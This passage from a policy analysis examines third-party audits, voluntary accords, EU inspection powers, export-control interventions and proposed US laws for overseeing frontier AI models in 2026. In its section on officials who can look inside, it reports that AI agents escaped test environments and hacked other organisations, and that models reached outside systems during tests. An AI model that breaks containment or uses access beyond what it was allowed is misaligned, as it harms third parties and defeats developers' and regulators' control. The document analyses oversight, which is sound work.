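The exception for similar models is reasonable for small updates, since evaluators are scarce and shouldn't spend weeks on a model that has barely changed. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, which is a weakness. The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse. A developer could insist on controlling what evaluators publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly tried to do this autumn, and then report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. Without an exception of this kind, though, a shortage of evaluators could block a harmless model for months. As a partial safeguard, the code requires a company that uses no outside evaluator to justify this to the Commission.

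The code also covers models already on sale. Signatories commit to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow basic rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### The White House accord

The most prominent federal demand for an outside audit is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

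The text fits on a page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its contents almost in full. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack other systems.
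2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design is sensible, partly because an auditor who reports to independent board members can turn to them if managers ignore a finding. The clause about hacking also responds to real events. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

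The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text supports Amodei's reading, since it leaves open that "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

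The accord itself had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
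| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. There is no date by which an auditor must complete an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without having been audited.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells such audits, so a rule that favoured established assessors would bring it business. She discloses this, and the accord, which is one page long, does have the gap she describes.

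Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows why the definition of independence matters. Eleven days before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) required that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine. Accenture, Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code, would almost certainly fail that test. Yet Anthropic could satisfy the accord by naming as its independent auditor either Accenture or METR, which takes no money from AI companies, and the public would see the same promise kept in both cases.

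The accord doesn't mention publishing the auditor's findings either. It only requires reports to the board committee.

State attorneys general had already asked for more in December 2025, when 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions. They asked for third-party audits that look for this behaviour, and for academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval. The attorneys general concentrated on people who come to harm while chatting, whereas the accord concentrates on hacking and weapons.

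Their letter wasn't an order, but attorneys general can sue under ordinary consumer protection laws, as Oregon and California have since done. These laws could also give the accord some force. If a company falsely announces that an independent auditor checks its controls, a state could argue that it has deceived its customers.

### Officials who can look inside

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had legal authority to inspect general-purpose AI models without an invitation from the developer. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for API access or the source code. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market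 and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million for a violation.

The first real test of these laws may come soon. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission had asked them in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

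The companies have a serious legal defence because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incident. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents were in those conditions when they broke into another company's computers. OpenAI could answer that the test was supposed to stay in a closed environment. The exemption may therefore have the odd effect of giving a company fewer duties because it lost control of an experiment. Europe's strongest inspection powers would then not cover some of the most dangerous work.

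The Commission could also ask whether the developers' released models came with adequate risk assessments and protection against theft. That would avoid the exemption, but it would also leave out much of what went wrong.

### The secret American review

The US government inspects models under a system that is officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order also provides for classified benchmarks. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

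By using classified tests, the review could find dangers that other evaluators miss. But the public can't judge how well it works, because the administration hasn't published the framework. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

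The organisations rightly accepted that some parts may have to stay confidential. Publishing a test question about nerve agents could help a terrorist, but publishing how long a review takes, what grounds can delay a model and who decides would not. Without published rules on these points, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

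### Stopping a model

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, showing how much a voluntary system can rely on other government powers. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Export law limits what companies can send abroad, and it also treats giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The government had barred Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national. A company that sells over the internet can't easily check every user's citizenship, so a ban on foreign users can amount to a ban on everyone.

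Later that month OpenAI agreed to the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. It had just seen what could happen to a company the government wanted to stop, so its consent was probably not entirely free. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, and the events of June support this.

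These interventions have affected releases more than any other outside pressure so far, and they are also the hardest to evaluate. A formal licensing law would normally list the grounds for refusing a model and let the company appeal. Export controls allowed the government to act within days, which could be vital if a model were about to help attackers shut down hospitals. But the same speed and discretion would let a government punish a company for its politics.

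Congress could replace the current ad hoc arrangements with a law. Hashim and colleagues compared three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
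| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability to third parties for a model's unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get the regulator's agreement before releasing an advanced model. Many countries treat new medicines this way. This approach prevents harm that a later recall couldn't undo, but it focuses on release, so a developer could still lose control of a model that it was only testing or using internally.

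The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem better, since evaluators inside the company could see unreleased models. They would also have the state authority that METR lacks. The Act's liability rule would give developers a reason to look for problems that no evaluator had thought of. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and as of 2026, several generations of models have come out in that much time.

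None of these proposals is law, and a president who wants companies to police themselves may not sign one.

### What companies have done differently

Legal duties have changed what companies publish. xAI and OpenAI published new frameworks in response to SB 53. Companies also faced pressure to do so from ratings and open letters, but the dates and the companies' own explanations suggest that the law was the reason.

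Companies may not be publishing what matters most. If California's allegations against OpenAI are correct, the state's investigators learned of far more incidents than the company had disclosed publicly. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, which will provide the first official statistics. The summaries will combine the reports and omit company names, so they may show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which company has the most.

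Changes in conduct are easiest to trace where the government intervened directly, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

The accord's effect is more doubtful. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced in October that METR was getting employee-like access, but Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators 17 days before he signed it. OpenAI's pilot also follows a promise Altman made before the accord. Both companies could meet the December deadline by naming evaluators they already work with. The other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, are a better test. If all four hire credible auditors within the same few weeks, the accord will deserve much of the credit.

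There is no good evidence yet on whether SB 53 reduces harm. The law has been in force for less than a year, and it deals mainly with disasters that are rare or have never happened, so a year without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the law had prevented one.

### Cost and competition

The companies that SB 53 covers could afford an audit, though opponents of these laws often warn about the cost of compliance. Even the highest estimate for a basic AAL-1 audit, $600,000, is about 0.12 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A continuous audit, at several million dollars a year, would be closer to 1 percent. Delay may be the bigger burden, if a shortage of auditors holds up a launch.

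Separate state laws create more compliance work for developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime", which Trump tried to counter with an executive order in December 2025. The criticism has some merit, since a developer will soon face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. States can reduce the problem by accepting one another's paperwork, and SB 53 already lets California recognise federal rules that meet its conditions. A strong federal law would be simpler still, but cancelling the state laws before Congress passes one would leave developers with almost no binding duties.

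Regulation could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and already know the officials. A revenue threshold helps small developers, but it is open to Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a cheap model from a small company might also be dangerous. Secret rules are harder to defend because, as ARI and the other organisations point out, a framework known only to the biggest developers puts smaller and open-source ones at a disadvantage. A newcomer that builds a very capable model wouldn't know what tests it had to pass, or whether it would have to withdraw the model a few days after launch.

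### Secrets and weak standards

SB 53 handles companies' need to protect secrets fairly well. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then check whether the redactions were honest. Neither the federal review nor the accord has such a public record.

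A poor standard is more dangerous than a leaked secret because the public may trust assessments based on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An early version of SB 813, for example, would have given developers with certified models a defence against some lawsuits, so a lenient certifier could have been very valuable to a careless company.

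It is also unclear whether anyone can write a good standard yet. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that specified today's tests in detail might soon require auditors to run tests that every model passes.

Lawmakers can partly avoid this by starting with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a company reported every incident it had to. The audit that California dropped was of this type, since it would have checked a company only against its own framework. Such an audit would be useful, but it would also give developers another reason to promise less. To prevent that, a regulator needs the power to reject a framework that is too weak. SB 53 doesn't provide this power, and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave out the binding standards that a regulator could use to judge a framework.
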